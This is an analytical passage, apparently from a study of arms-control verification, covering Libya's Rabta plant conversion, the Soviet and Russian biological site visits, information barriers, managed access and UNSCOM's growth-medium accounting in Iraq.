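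France and Germany objected. According to British diplomats cited in the cable, the Germans said informally that they would rather see Rabta destroyed. A German delegate also told the Americans that the plant was a dilemma for politicians in Berlin because of past "illegal" transfers of equipment to Libya. Germany wanted to see the conversion plan before it agreed to anything, which was a reasonable request whatever its other motives.

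Part of the dispute was about procedure. The treaty has a demanding process for amendments and a quicker one for technical changes to its annexes. A technical change passes if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. Some delegations doubted that adding a right to convert was a technical change. The OPCW's legal adviser, Santiago Oñate, thought it was, and he was preparing a paper to argue this.

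There was a fair argument for moving the deadline. It was presumably meant to make the original members finish promptly, and Libya could not have met it because it had passed before Libya joined. But a right that expires also rewards states for joining early, and latecomers lose less by waiting if they can have the deadline moved.

The Council recommended the change unanimously in October. A cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* calls this the Americans' "one essential goal" for the session. In *Cablegate*, Javits, the American ambassador to the OPCW, reported that Russia was the most notable of the holdouts that agreed late, and that India and Pakistan had needed long discussions. Germany warned that it might still have to object on procedural grounds if its parliament could not consider the change in time.

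The change became paragraph 72bis of Part V. For a state that joins after the original six years, the Executive Council sets a date for submitting requests, and the Conference then sets the earliest practicable deadline for completing the conversion. The conversion must finish within six years of the treaty taking effect for that state. Everything else in Section D still applies. Libya therefore got more time, but not the kind of weaker conditions that Iran later obtained for Fordow.

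The Conference approved the plan for Rabta on 30 November 2004, before the change had taken effect. OPCW's *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya to Use the Chemical Weapons Production* (2004), the text of decision C-9/DEC.9, made the approval depend on the change and gave Libya three years from the date of the change to finish, the period Libya had proposed. The Director-General had reported that the request fully met the conditions for conversion. A week before the Conference's decision, the Executive Council had approved plans for the first phase, the destruction work, and for verifying it.

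### A slow conversion

The change took effect in 2005, so Libya should have finished in 2008, but it still had not done so in November 2009. That month, Ahmed Hesnawy, the head of Libya's chemical weapons destruction programme, told American diplomats that the work at Rabta would be complete by 31 December. He had told the company that would run the factory to be ready for OPCW inspectors on 1 January. The cable recording this, in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), also mentions that the European Union had reservations about Libya's request for an extension.

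An Italian contact gave the diplomats a less flattering explanation for the delay. He said the Italian contractor had finished its work at Rabta, and Libya was putting off the last step, buying chemicals for making medicines. He thought Libya wanted to keep some leverage and hold out for more "compensation". This is one unnamed person's opinion, and nothing in the cable confirms it. But any conversion deal that comes with outside help has this weakness, because the owner may gain more by leaving the conversion unfinished.

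A factory that has not started production is also awkward for inspectors. They can confirm that the weapons equipment has gone, which matters most, but they can't yet check the plant's output against its stated business. The treaty's annual reports and quantity figures are useful only once production starts.

Libya missed the deadline in the decision, and other states were late too. The Third Review Conference noted in 2013 that states had failed to complete all destruction and conversion on time. By the end of 2018, every declared plant had been destroyed or converted, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019). In 2024, inspectors visited two converted plants in Libya, presumably the two factories at Rabta. If so, inspectors were still returning there twenty years after the Conference approved the plan.

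### The shells that Libya did not declare

Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011. That November the new authorities told the OPCW about chemical weapons that the old government had kept out of its declaration. In January 2012 inspectors visited the weapons at a desert depot far from Rabta and confirmed that they included several hundred chemical munitions, mostly artillery shells. In 2004 Libya had declared empty bombs and bulk containers of mustard agent, but no filled munitions.

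Libya destroyed the last of its Category 1 weapons, those based on Schedule 1 chemicals, in May 2014. In November 2017 the OPCW verified the destruction of the remaining Category 2 chemicals at a waste treatment plant in Germany.

The conversion of Rabta may have been genuine despite the discovery, since a state can convert one site honestly while lying about its stocks. Section D covers the plant, and even a complete inspection there could have revealed nothing about shells in a distant depot. Good results at Rabta therefore did not show that Libya had given up chemical weapons.

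But the hidden shells weaken the baseline for Rabta. A state has to declare how much of each agent its plants made, and that total should match what it still holds plus what it used, lost or destroyed. If the undeclared shells contained mustard agent from Rabta, Libya had either understated the plant's production or given a false account of where the agent went. Inspectors would then have reason to check the rest of Libya's account of the plant, including its list of specialised equipment.

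Demolition doesn't solve this problem either. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared (United Nations, 2024), but the OPCW was never able to verify that the declaration was accurate and complete. It documented numerous uses of chemical weapons in the country after Syria joined the treaty, and its inspectors kept returning to Syria's main research centre. In its 2025 paper, the OPCW concluded that the former government had continually tried to mislead it about the extent of the programme.

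### Demolish or convert

The treaty treats the two options differently both during the work and afterwards.

| | Demolition | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment | Owner destroys it | Owner destroys it |
| Ordinary equipment | Owner destroys it | Owner may keep it |
| Buildings | Owner destroys them | Owner removes the special features and may keep the rest |
| Later use | None | Peaceful work without Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals |
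| Inspection afterwards | Ends once inspectors confirm the destruction | Ten years of open access, then whatever the Executive Council decides |

Demolition is better than conversion for preventing a return to weapons work at the same site. An owner who has kept the buildings, power supply, pumps and storage tanks could restart sooner than one starting from an empty field. The time saved depends on how much of the original difficulty lay in the specialised equipment. If that equipment took years to acquire and suppliers now watch for such orders, the remaining pumps and buildings save the owner little time.

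Demolishing a laboratory leaves the staff and their knowledge, and it ends the inspectors' right to return. The state can build another plant somewhere else, and inspectors will no longer have a routine reason to talk to the same engineers. Conversion keeps at least some of those people where inspectors can see their work for ten years. It also keeps a trained team together, which would help a government that wanted to restart the weapons work. I expect the inspectors' access to staff to matter more while the inspections last, and the risk from keeping the team together to matter more after they end.

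Either conversion or demolition can cost less. Conversion saves useful buildings, but the owner has to pay for new equipment and usually for at least ten years of verification. Converting Rabta required an Italian contractor, a change to the treaty and more than five years of work. Demolition also costs money, but the spending ends once the site is cleared. Jobs are a stronger reason to convert, especially in a town that depends on one plant. The annex allows for this by calling for the economic need to be stated, although a government can describe almost any factory as economically necessary.

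Conversion may also encourage disclosure, because a government has less reason to leave a valuable factory off its declaration if it can keep the buildings. This may have helped at Rabta, but the evidence is weak. The United States had been accusing Libya over the plant for more than fifteen years, so leaving it out would not have hidden it. Libya did leave out the shells, which nobody had offered to let it keep. The incentive probably works best for plants that other governments don't yet know about, but outsiders have the most difficulty telling whether it worked in those cases.

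For a chemical plant, conversion under Section D is a reasonable choice if the owner has a real civilian use for the site and has given a credible account of its past. If the owner has already used a civilian business there as cover, the case for demolition is much stronger. UN inspectors chose demolition for the Al Hakam plant and supervised it in 1996.

The chemical rules would be much weaker at a biological site. Their central condition is the destruction of specialised equipment, but UNMOVIC found no such equipment in Iraq's biological programme, so an owner could comply and still keep the whole production line. A ban on listed agents would also help less, because vaccine makers need some of them. Conditions for a biological site would have to rely more on limits on the size and type of equipment, records of seed stocks, and inspectors' right to return at short notice.

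## Negotiating access, and what a prepared host can hide

The right to return to a site is of little use if the owner can keep rooms locked or decide where the site ends. Britain and the United States ran into both problems between 1991 and 1994, when they tried to check the Soviet Union's biological institutes and then Russia's.

David Kelly (not the Robert Kelley who inspected South Africa) took part in all the visits, and his chapter in the VERTIC yearbook describes them from the visitors' side. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat deputy head who later defected, hosted the earliest ones and gives his version in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). The teams' official reports were still secret when Kelly wrote in 2002, so outsiders depend heavily on these two accounts. They agree on many details, but Kelly cites Alibek's memoir, so they are not fully independent.

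### Preparing the cover story

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected in October 1989. Alibek recalls that Pasechnik failed to return from a trip to Paris, but *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), an article based on Pasechnik's first interview, says he defected on a business trip to Britain.

By then Biopreparat had been preparing for foreign visitors for more than a year. Alibek took charge of this work in 1988. A task force received the equivalent of $400,000 to create a cover story, or "legend", for the institutes. Its staff drew up blueprints for an imaginary biodefence plant, complete with government orders demanding the strictest safety standards, to explain why supposedly civilian sites had so much high-containment space. They also wrote a manual of likely questions, such as what a room was for, with answers for workers to memorise.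 The most suspicious equipment would go into hidden storage. That same year, according to Alibek and Handelman, Mikhail Gorbachev signed a decree ordering mobile production equipment, so that weapons lines could be moved before inspectors reached them.

The colonel whose institute ran the task force warned that only the most gullible visitor would believe the legend that the giant fermenters made pesticide. Alibek rejected his report and sent him back to work.

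Pasechnik's defection gave Western governments a detailed description of several institutes, but Soviet officials also learned from it which secrets they had lost. They decided to destroy everything related to weapons at his institute and make it actually civilian. By the time Western inspectors arrived, the institute he knew best had probably changed more than the others.

The American and British governments confronted Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information, and in 1990 he invited them to visit Biopreparat sites. Diplomats then had to settle how many people could come, which vaccinations they needed, how long each visit would last, where each site ended, and what the team could enter and record. Kelly says these long negotiations gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up.

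The two sides remember the choice of sites differently. Kelly says the teams went to four institutes because Pasechnik had known them well. Alibek says his superior, General Yury Kalinin, told him to decide which installations Biopreparat could "sacrifice". Both may be true, if the Soviet side offered places it knew the visitors would ask for. But a host that helps choose the sites can leave out those for which it has no cover story.

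### Four institutes in January 1991

The fifteen visitors had two days at each institute. At the first, an immunology institute south of Moscow, the hosts tried to use up the time. They had told the bus driver not to hurry. The director talked about his research for most of the morning and then served a large lunch, which left only a few hours for the inspection that day. This institute did mostly theoretical and defensive work, so the hosts had little to hide.

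The hosts had much more to hide at Obolensk, which worked on bacteria. The director told the visitors they could see whatever they liked but might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine if they entered certain laboratories. Alibek had ordered the staff to disinfect the whole place the weekend before, and he writes that the visitors could have walked through in shirtsleeves. According to Kelly, the hosts used quarantine as a pretext to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and the chambers where researchers tested airborne agents.

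The visitors also asked to see a building that housed an explosive test chamber. Alibek and Handelman recount that the guide first said he had lost the key to one room, and then that the light bulb had gone. When Christopher Davis, who led the British group, took out a torch, the guide tried to grab it. Davis eventually shone the torch into the room and saw dents in the walls, which he took for explosion marks. The guide said workmen had made them with hammers while fitting a bad door.

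The guide's answer was a mistake. Under the script, staff were supposed to admit to the explosions and say that they were testing defences against airborne germs. That lie would have been much harder to refute, and the visitors would have learned less from it, because the BWC permits protective work and a defensive programme might well need such a chamber.

At Koltsovo, a virus institute in Siberia, technical staff told the visitors they did research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Kelly says the officials could not properly explain why the virus was there. Its presence was damaging whatever its purpose, because by Alibek's account a World Health Organization resolution confined Soviet smallpox stocks to an institute in Moscow. Biopreparat had expected this problem and asked to move the Moscow strains to Siberia, which would have provided an excuse for having the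 virus there, but the health ministry refused.

The hosts kept the visitors on the ground floor of one of the main research buildings at Koltsovo, below the floors where work on smallpox and other deadly viruses took place. When the visitors asked to take air samples and swabs, Alibek said that he had no instructions about letting samples leave the country. He offered to ask Moscow, provided the visitors waited for an answer, but they let the matter drop. The hosts had feared for months that the visitors would bring equipment that could detect viral DNA on the spot, but they had not brought any.

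At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the staff could not remove a large milling machine because it was too heavy. A deputy director said it was for milling salt. Kelly reports the same explanation and adds that the hosts passed off test chambers as agricultural equipment and misrepresented their studies of plague.

Kelly calls the visits unsatisfactory for both sides, though each gained something. Biopreparat told its superiors that the foreigners were suspicious but could prove nothing, while Kelly thought that what he saw confirmed Pasechnik's account. These views are compatible, since the visits strengthened the visitors' belief in a weapons programme but gave them little evidence that would convince anyone else.

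### The return visit

Gorbachev had attached no conditions to his invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team went to four American sites: Dugway in Utah, Fort Detrick in Maryland, Pine Bluff in Arkansas and a vaccine plant in Pennsylvania. The first three had worked on biological weapons before the United States gave up such weapons in 1969.

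The visitors found decaying storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons. According to Kelly, the Soviet side claimed these showed a mothballed capability. He calls this an obvious attempt to match Western complaints about the Soviet programme, but someone who leaves old equipment standing may intend to use it again.

Alibek was on the team and describes a split between its scientists and its officers. At Fort Detrick the officers insisted on seeing a building that their briefing in Moscow had identified as a test chamber. It contained a heap of grey powder, which the Americans said was salt for winter roads. A Soviet colonel tasted it and confirmed it was salt. The visitors in Leningrad had heard much the same explanation about the milling machine but had no equally simple way to test it.

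At Pine Bluff, another officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it was one. Alibek noticed thick dust and a notebook dated 1973. In a former weapons-filling plant, he found biologists grafting bird skin onto mice for research on organ transplants. He concluded that the Americans no longer had a weapons programme.

The official conclusion was the opposite. Alibek and Handelman say that Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary to the team's report claiming that its observations proved an American programme existed. The military directorate in charge of biological weapons then recommended that Russia continue its own offensive research. Alibek thought that Kalinin needed an American threat to keep Biopreparat running.

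Kelly regards reciprocity as the first step in the loss of Western confidence, because it drew attention away from Russia and let Moscow make counter-accusations. He concedes that it kept the process going and may have helped Soviet officials persuade the directors of secret institutes to admit foreigners. He does not mention that it also helped the West gain one of its most valuable sources, Alibek, who resigned from Biopreparat over the rewritten conclusion. When Alibek decided to leave Russia later in 1992, he sent a message to an American defence official he had met on the trip. He confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived its visitors in 1991.

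### The promises of September 1992

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, banned offensive biological work in April 1992. That August the American and British foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that they feared parts of the programme were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. Urban, who obtained the letter, reports that it mentioned work on an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague.

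Officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and produced a joint statement that became known as the Trilateral Agreement. The State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) contains the text. Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines, closed its test site, and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. It agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping". The visitors had to respect commercial secrets, and Russia could make comparable visits in return.

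The same phrase about unrestricted access appears in a passage on military sites, but Russia promised much less there. The governments agreed only to set up working groups to address such visits. Kelly says the agreement envisaged six groups. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard, the record of Parliament, only one ever met, and it met twice.

In November 1992 Russia invited Western observers to an official inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in St Petersburg, formerly Leningrad. A commission of senior Russian academics formally ran it, but Kelly says the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russians watched. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. The observers found the inquiry superficial and were unhappy with some of the work still going on.

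Urban visited the institute with a television crew the next month. Its new director told him that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, although Russia had already admitted its role to the United Nations. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said that Biopreparat's staff simply denied the allegations when his ministry raised them. "So what can we do?" he asked.

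The diplomats who sign an access deal may not control the site or know what happens there. Alibek says that Biopreparat kept the Soviet foreign ministry officially uninformed about the programme even while the ministry answered Western complaints. One deputy minister told him that a reply was untrue and then signed it.

### What the detailed terms cost

American and British teams visited four Russian sites under the agreement: Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. (A minister quoted in Hansard (1994) counted five, probably because he included the St Petersburg inquiry.) Kelly reports that at the first three sites the teams saw signs of weapons work since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, test chambers, room for weapons-filling lines, and far more containment than the current work needed.

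The governments had agreed on 24 hours' notice, although the visitors sometimes gave more, usually by announcing a Monday visit on the Friday before. Kelly says this left a facility almost no warning, yet he also thought the Russian sites were clearly prepared. Short notice works best when the host has to stop or move an activity before visitors arrive, and is much less effective if the host removed the equipment and rehearsed the staff years ago.

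The site boundary caused more trouble. The visitors could choose only four sites, and Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their locations with other organisations that worried the visitors. Russia insisted on a legal definition of each site, so a different organisation next door counted as another site even if the two worked together. The Russians offered to open adjoining sites if the visitors gave up others on their list. At Pokrov, the Russians denied any relationship with an associated research institute. An inspector who suspects that a production line has moved to the next building needs a site boundary defined by the perimeter fence, shared pipes or shared staff rather than by legal ownership.

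In 1994 the three governments discussed "Rules of the Road" for future visits, including a two-day limit and objectives that both sides would have to agree on in advance. Inspectors need a clear purpose, and Kelly lists the lack of one among the problems. But a host who has approved the objectives knows what to prepare and can refuse questions about anything else.

Kelly says it was impossible to deal with documents during the 1991 visits. Without them, the visitors relied heavily on what a room looked like and whether their guide's explanation was plausible. Documents might have made them less dependent on their guides. In South Africa, inspectors could compare the production logs with electricity records and transfer registers.

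The visitors got useful information from staff mostly when managers lost control of the conversation, as at Koltsovo. A procedure agreed in May 1993 required the host to provide staff authorised to discuss past work. This was an improvement, but the host may rehearse these staff beforehand. The whispered warning in St Petersburg suggests that inspectors should insist on private interviews and on choosing whom they meet.

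The teams were also small. The early ones had at most fifteen people, including interpreters and logistical staff, so every diplomat or intelligence officer took a place that a fermentation engineer or virologist might have filled. According to Kelly, they could make a preliminary evaluation but needed a broader range of skills to follow it up. Few members had verification experience, though some later became key inspectors in Iraq.

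All these limits mattered less than the exclusion of military sites. Before the first visits, a general in the defence ministry's biological directorate had told Alibek that no foreigner would get into military sites. Zilinskas lists the ministry's major weapons facilities in the 1980s as institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk and a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island. The visits covered none of these. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* reports that the defence ministry funded Biopreparat and a lieutenant general ran it, but Kelly places it at the edge of the weapons programme. Between 1991 and 1994 the Western teams saw seven sites in all, while Biopreparat alone had about forty.

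### Managed access

The May 1993 procedure also introduced managed access, which sets agreed limits on what inspectors may see and record. For example, a drug company might cover a fermenter's control panel but let inspectors test the fermenter's contents. The inspectors learn whether it contains a forbidden organism, while the company keeps its production method secret.

Kelly thinks managed access worked at Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool that the Russians visited in March 1994. They suspected it of making anthrax. It had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. British officials helped the company prepare, and Kelly says it handled the Russian requests comfortably and showed that it had never done prohibited work. Kelly was a British government adviser, so this is one side's account, and he does not say whether the Russians were convinced.

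A few weeks earlier, the Russians had visited two Pfizer sites in the United States, a concession made to keep the three-country deal alive. One of the sites, at Vigo in Indiana, had been an American anthrax and weapons-filling plant in the Second World War, and its remains clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it took Vice-President Al Gore's personal intervention to get the visits approved. Kelly thinks the visits probably did not harm the company's business. But they alarmed the American drug industry, and he believes this reaction contributed to the United States' rejection in 2001 of the BWC protocol, which would have created an inspection system for the whole treaty.

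An inspector learns little from a refusal of access if innocent hosts often refuse too. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a site is hiding weapons work. If 80% of guilty hosts would refuse to open a certain room, and 60% of innocent hosts would also refuse to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the probability only to about 57%. Now suppose that innocent hosts usually find another way to answer the inspector's question, and only 10% leave it unanswered. If 80% of guilty hosts leave it unanswered, the lack of an answer raises the probability from 50% to about 89%.

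Managed access depends on honest hosts trying to offer alternatives. Kelly writes that it failed in Russia because it requires a high level of cooperation. Visitors judged each restriction together with its explanation, and the explanations were often poor. Abuse of managed access can also leave inspectors more suspicious than when they arrived, so an honest host has reason to offer more than the rules require.

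### How the process ended

Russia's 1994 presentation on its past programme had disappointed the two Western governments, and the three sides disagreed about access to military sites and the rules for future visits. In October 1995 they added sites active before 1975 to the list of unresolved issues. They also failed to agree on access to sites in other countries, including the former Soviet republics. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, but got no answer.

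Russia's refusal to open its military sites or give a full account was the main cause of the failure, but Kelly also blames a collective lack of resolve. The United States and Britain had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed.

Kelly writes that the Trilateral Agreement "failed dramatically", but later in the same chapter calls it "a significant achievement". The achievements he lists mostly concern the past. The process confirmed Pasechnik's account, produced evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC from 1975 to 1991, and encouraged Yeltsin to admit this in 1992. Kelly did not think the visits had found a "smoking gun", so the case still rested partly on intelligence.

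The evidence of real change was weaker. Obolensk destroyed or dismantled some of its facilities and equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk changed the use of some of theirs. Kelly is unsure how much of this was due to the visits. Obolensk was short of money and had commercial reasons to find civilian work.

The visits failed to establish whether Russia had stopped the programme. Western assessments differed widely. Some experts thought it was still running, while others thought it was dormant or beyond revival. Kelly says political interpretation influenced the technical findings, which he thinks is to some extent inevitable when the host has not given a full account.

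### A machine that answers yes or no

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002 and involved the United States, Russia and the IAEA, tried to use equipment to solve the secrecy problem for nuclear material. It was separate from the similarly named Trilateral Agreement of 1992, which was about biological weapons and involved Britain, the United States and Russia.

The two nuclear powers had more weapons material than they needed and were considering placing some of it under permanent IAEA monitoring. The agency would have to confirm that a container really held weapons plutonium. But its inspectors could not see the raw measurements, which might reveal secrets useful to someone building a bomb. According to Mayhew, in *Verification Is Possible*, the experts reduced the problem to three questions:

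- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
- Is there more of it than a threshold mass set for that facility?

With an information barrier, the owner would put the container inside a large closed box. A detector would measure the energies of its gamma rays, which show whether plutonium is present and which isotopes it contains. A second instrument would count neutrons to estimate the mass. Electronics inside the box would compare the readings with agreed, unclassified reference values, and the inspectors would see only a green light for yes or a red light for no. If anyone opened the box during a secret measurement, the system would shut down.

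The inspectors must then trust the box, but an owner who built it could rig the green light. If the IAEA supplied it, the owner would worry that it recorded secrets and would want to examine it by undisclosed methods. The agency would then have to make sure nobody had tampered with it. Mayhew says that an owner who rejected the equipment might not explain why or even give it back. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but they had not finished when the American and Russian governments ended the initiative in 2002. American and Russian scientists carried on and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. The IAEA would still have to authenticate any such system before using it.

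An information barrier can protect secrets without relying on the host to choose which rooms to close, but it can test only the items presented to it. A green light would confirm that a declared container held plutonium, but not whether the owner had kept other containers back. The method also works only when the thing being measured matters regardless of the owner's intentions. The ban on listed chemicals at a converted chemical plant would meet that condition. A similar device might have detected smallpox at Koltsovo without revealing anything else about the samples, if the hosts had let inspectors choose where to collect them. It would not have helped with the explosive chamber at Obolensk, where the dispute was about what the room was for.

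## Checking equipment, materials and output against the stated purpose

Inspectors test a stated purpose by working out what it would require. If the owner says a plant makes animal feed, they ask what a feed plant of that size would need, including raw materials, power, staff, storage and customers. They then check whether the plant lacks any of these or has anything that making feed would not require.

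When the host has had time to prepare, missing records of ordinary business are often better evidence than suspicious equipment. Staff can remove a suspicious machine in a night, but faking a working business is harder because a real one leaves years of invoices, repair bills and complaints, and other companies hold copies of many of them.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Each of the usual signs of weapons work has an innocent explanation that is sometimes true.

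| What inspectors look at | What looks suspicious | Innocent explanation | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and output | Equipment that could make far more than the plant reports making | New plant, weak demand or a lack of spare parts | Power bills, maintenance logs, delivery records |
| Containment | Sealed rooms and filtered air beyond what the product needs | Inherited building, or plans to handle riskier organisms | Design papers and a dated list of organisms |
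| Aerosol test chambers | Any chamber for testing airborne germs | Research on vaccines, masks or the spread of disease | Laboratory notebooks, funding records |
| Filling lines | Machines that could load munitions | Filling vaccine vials or pesticide drums | Orders for the containers |
| Waste treatment | Capacity to sterilise far more waste than the plant should produce | Strict local rules, or room to expand | Permits and operating logs |
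| Guards | Soldiers, watchtowers, several fences | Theft, terrorism, dangerous stocks | Comparison with similar plants nearby |
| Staff backgrounds | Scientists from the old weapons programme | They may be the only qualified people available | Payroll, job histories, private interviews |
| Publications | Scientists who publish nothing | Trade secrets, or routine work not worth publishing | Internal reports, patents |
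| Sales records | Few customers or none | New business, or a state that distributes the product itself | Invoices that inspectors check with the buyers |

Comparing capacity with output is especially useful because inspectors can quantify the difference. Suppose a plant could make 1,000 tonnes of feed a year and its owner reports 50. Running at 5% of capacity would bankrupt most businesses, but a state-owned plant may not need to make a profit, and a country under sanctions may be unable to buy spare parts. If the power bill shows that the plant used enough electricity to make 400 tonnes, the owner has to explain what the extra electricity was used for.

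Staff backgrounds are weak evidence at a converted site, because former weapons scientists will often be there whether or not the work is now peaceful. Inspectors learn more from the mix of skills. For example, it would be odd for an animal feed plant to employ fifteen microbiologists and nobody who understands animal nutrition.

An inspector who finds several signs can combine them by multiplying odds. Suppose that, before the visit, the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance of weapons work, or odds of 1 to 9. The inspector also has rough estimates of how common three signs are at each kind of site:

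| Sign | At weapons sites | At innocent sites | Ratio | Chance of weapons work given this sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy guard | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Excess containment | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| No paying customers | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |

If the signs are independent, the three together multiply the odds by 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 and raise the chance of weapons work to about 87%. But they may not be independent, because an innocent laboratory that handles dangerous organisms would have both good containment and heavy guards. If the guards add no information once the containment is known, the odds rise only thirtyfold and the chance is about 77%. In practice nobody has good figures for how common these signs are, so the calculation is more useful for avoiding double counting than for producing a number.

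### What VEREX found

The government experts who assessed 21 possible verification measures for the Biological Weapons Convention faced the same problem. Their group, VEREX, met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993. Its first list had 12 off-site measures, such as satellite surveillance, declarations and monitoring of scientific publications, and nine on-site measures, including interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring by instruments or resident staff.

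VEREX asked whether each measure could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose trade secrets. Its *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could be relied on to establish whether a state was breaking the treaty. The experts thought some measures were inherently unable to distinguish permitted from prohibited activity on their own.

The experts then examined five combinations of measures as examples. One consisted of declarations, shared information, satellite surveillance and visual inspection. Another combined interviews, visual checks, identification of key equipment, audits and sampling in one on-site inspection. The experts wanted to know whether measures used together could do more than the sum of what each could do separately. For example, an inspector can use a declaration to decide which rooms to ask about and an audit to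 decide which answers to doubt.

VEREX found that some combinations of measures "may enhance the capabilities" of individual measures, that some limitations would remain, and that certain combinations could add to the limitations. This is more cautious than the finding it is sometimes remembered for, that combinations work better than single measures. Revill and colleagues write that the report found combinations would strengthen the convention, but the sentence they quote refers to "some of the potential verification measures" and doesn't mention combinations.

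The group had little practical evidence. It heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The countries reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. This was encouraging for the drug industry, but all three countries had volunteered, and neither trial tested whether inspectors could catch a host who was lying.

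### Al Hakam and the missing growth medium

UN inspectors had to check whether the Al Hakam site matched its stated purpose of making cheap bulk animal feed. The guard towers did not fit that business, and neither did the scattered buildings, because long distances between them add to the cost of moving material. The feed had also been tested on only three chickens, fewer than a company selling chicken feed would normally use.

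But each oddity had a possible innocent explanation. Iraq had been at war for most of the 1980s, which is a reason to spread buildings out and guard them. An inspector could reasonably have concluded that the site was a badly planned state factory.

The stronger evidence came from import records. UNSCOM asked supplier countries what they had sold to Iraq and learned of very large purchases of growth medium, a nutrient mixture that laboratories use to grow bacteria. UNSCOM told the Security Council in 1995 that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, mostly in 1988. Iraqi officials said the medium was for diagnosing infections in hospitals.

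Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes:

39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes accounted for = 17 tonnes missing

Iraq said that it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the 1991 war. That story was difficult to disprove, since there had been riots and many records were gone. A different subtraction was much harder for Iraq to answer. UNSCOM estimated that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg of such medium a year. Even if the powder stayed usable for five years, hospitals would have needed at most one tonne:

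39 tonnes imported − 1 tonne of hospital use = 38 tonnes without a civilian explanation

This calculation does not depend on what happened in the riots. It shows that the original purchase, including the 22 tonnes that Iraq could still present, made no sense for hospitals. The packaging was also wrong for hospital use. Much of the medium came in drums of 25 kg or more, while hospital laboratories usually buy small containers because the powder spoils after opening.

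The size of the gap matters too. To use 39 tonnes in five years, hospitals would have needed 7.8 tonnes a year, about 39 times UNSCOM's estimate. No plausible error in the hospital figures could explain that difference. In South Africa, by contrast, a small error in measuring the depleted uranium could explain the whole apparent shortfall in the material balance.

The medium also didn't support the claim that Al Hakam had been built to make feed. High-grade medium is expensive, so a manufacturer would probably lose money growing chicken feed protein on it. Inspectors had found a large purchase with no civilian use and a fermentation plant whose civilian business did not explain its design. Neither finding proved that the medium had gone to the plant, but together they left Iraq with fewer possible explanations.

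On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at Al Hakam, but it still denied having put them into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Later that month Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to a large collection of documents at a farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

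After months of questions about the growth medium, Iraq made its first admission more than five weeks before the defection that people sometimes credit with exposing the programme. Iraq also had a reason to answer because it wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions. The defection did lead to the disclosure of the filled weapons, which inspectors could not have inferred from purchases of growth medium alone.

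The demolition of the Al Hakam plant in 1996 could not settle how much agent Iraq had made. Inspectors could estimate a maximum from the missing growth medium, but the true amount might have been much lower, because medium spoils, batches fail and staff throw material away. Inspectors were still arguing with Iraq about these quantities in 2002 and 2003.

### Years of monitoring in Iraq

Iraq still had fermenters in vaccine plants, breweries and universities, and UNSCOM needed to know whether anyone was using them for weapons. The Security Council approved a long-term monitoring plan in October 1991. Iraq did not accept it until November 1993, and full biological monitoring began only in 1995.

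Iraq had to declare its dual-use sites and equipment and update the declarations every six months. Inspectors visited each site to record its layout, equipment and normal work, then decided how closely to watch it. Several methods covered one another's gaps:

- Inspectors attached numbered tags to important equipment, so that they could tell if someone moved or replaced it. Tags were no help with a machine that Iraq had never declared.
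- Cameras at some sites recorded activity between visits. They could show that a plant was running at night, but usually not which organism was in a tank.
- From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers both had to notify the UN about sales of listed dual-use goods. Inspectors could compare the two notices and then look for the item on arrival. Smuggled goods and equipment that Iraq built itself would not appear in either notice.
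- Inspectors based in Baghdad made repeated visits, many of them without warning. They could take samples, examine records and question staff about changes since the last visit.

Suppose a camera shows a tagged fermenter standing idle for six months while the plant's purchases of growth medium double. Neither fact is suspicious on its own, but they don't fit together, so the next team can ask what the extra medium was for.

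The monitoring system was better at detecting changes than at revealing past work. Inspectors who start watching a plant after its owner has cleaned it will record the civilian work as normal. They also need a fairly complete list of sites, because cameras at declared laboratories don't show what happens at undeclared ones. The system stopped when UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, after which nobody could check whether the tagged equipment was still in place.

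### What a sample can show

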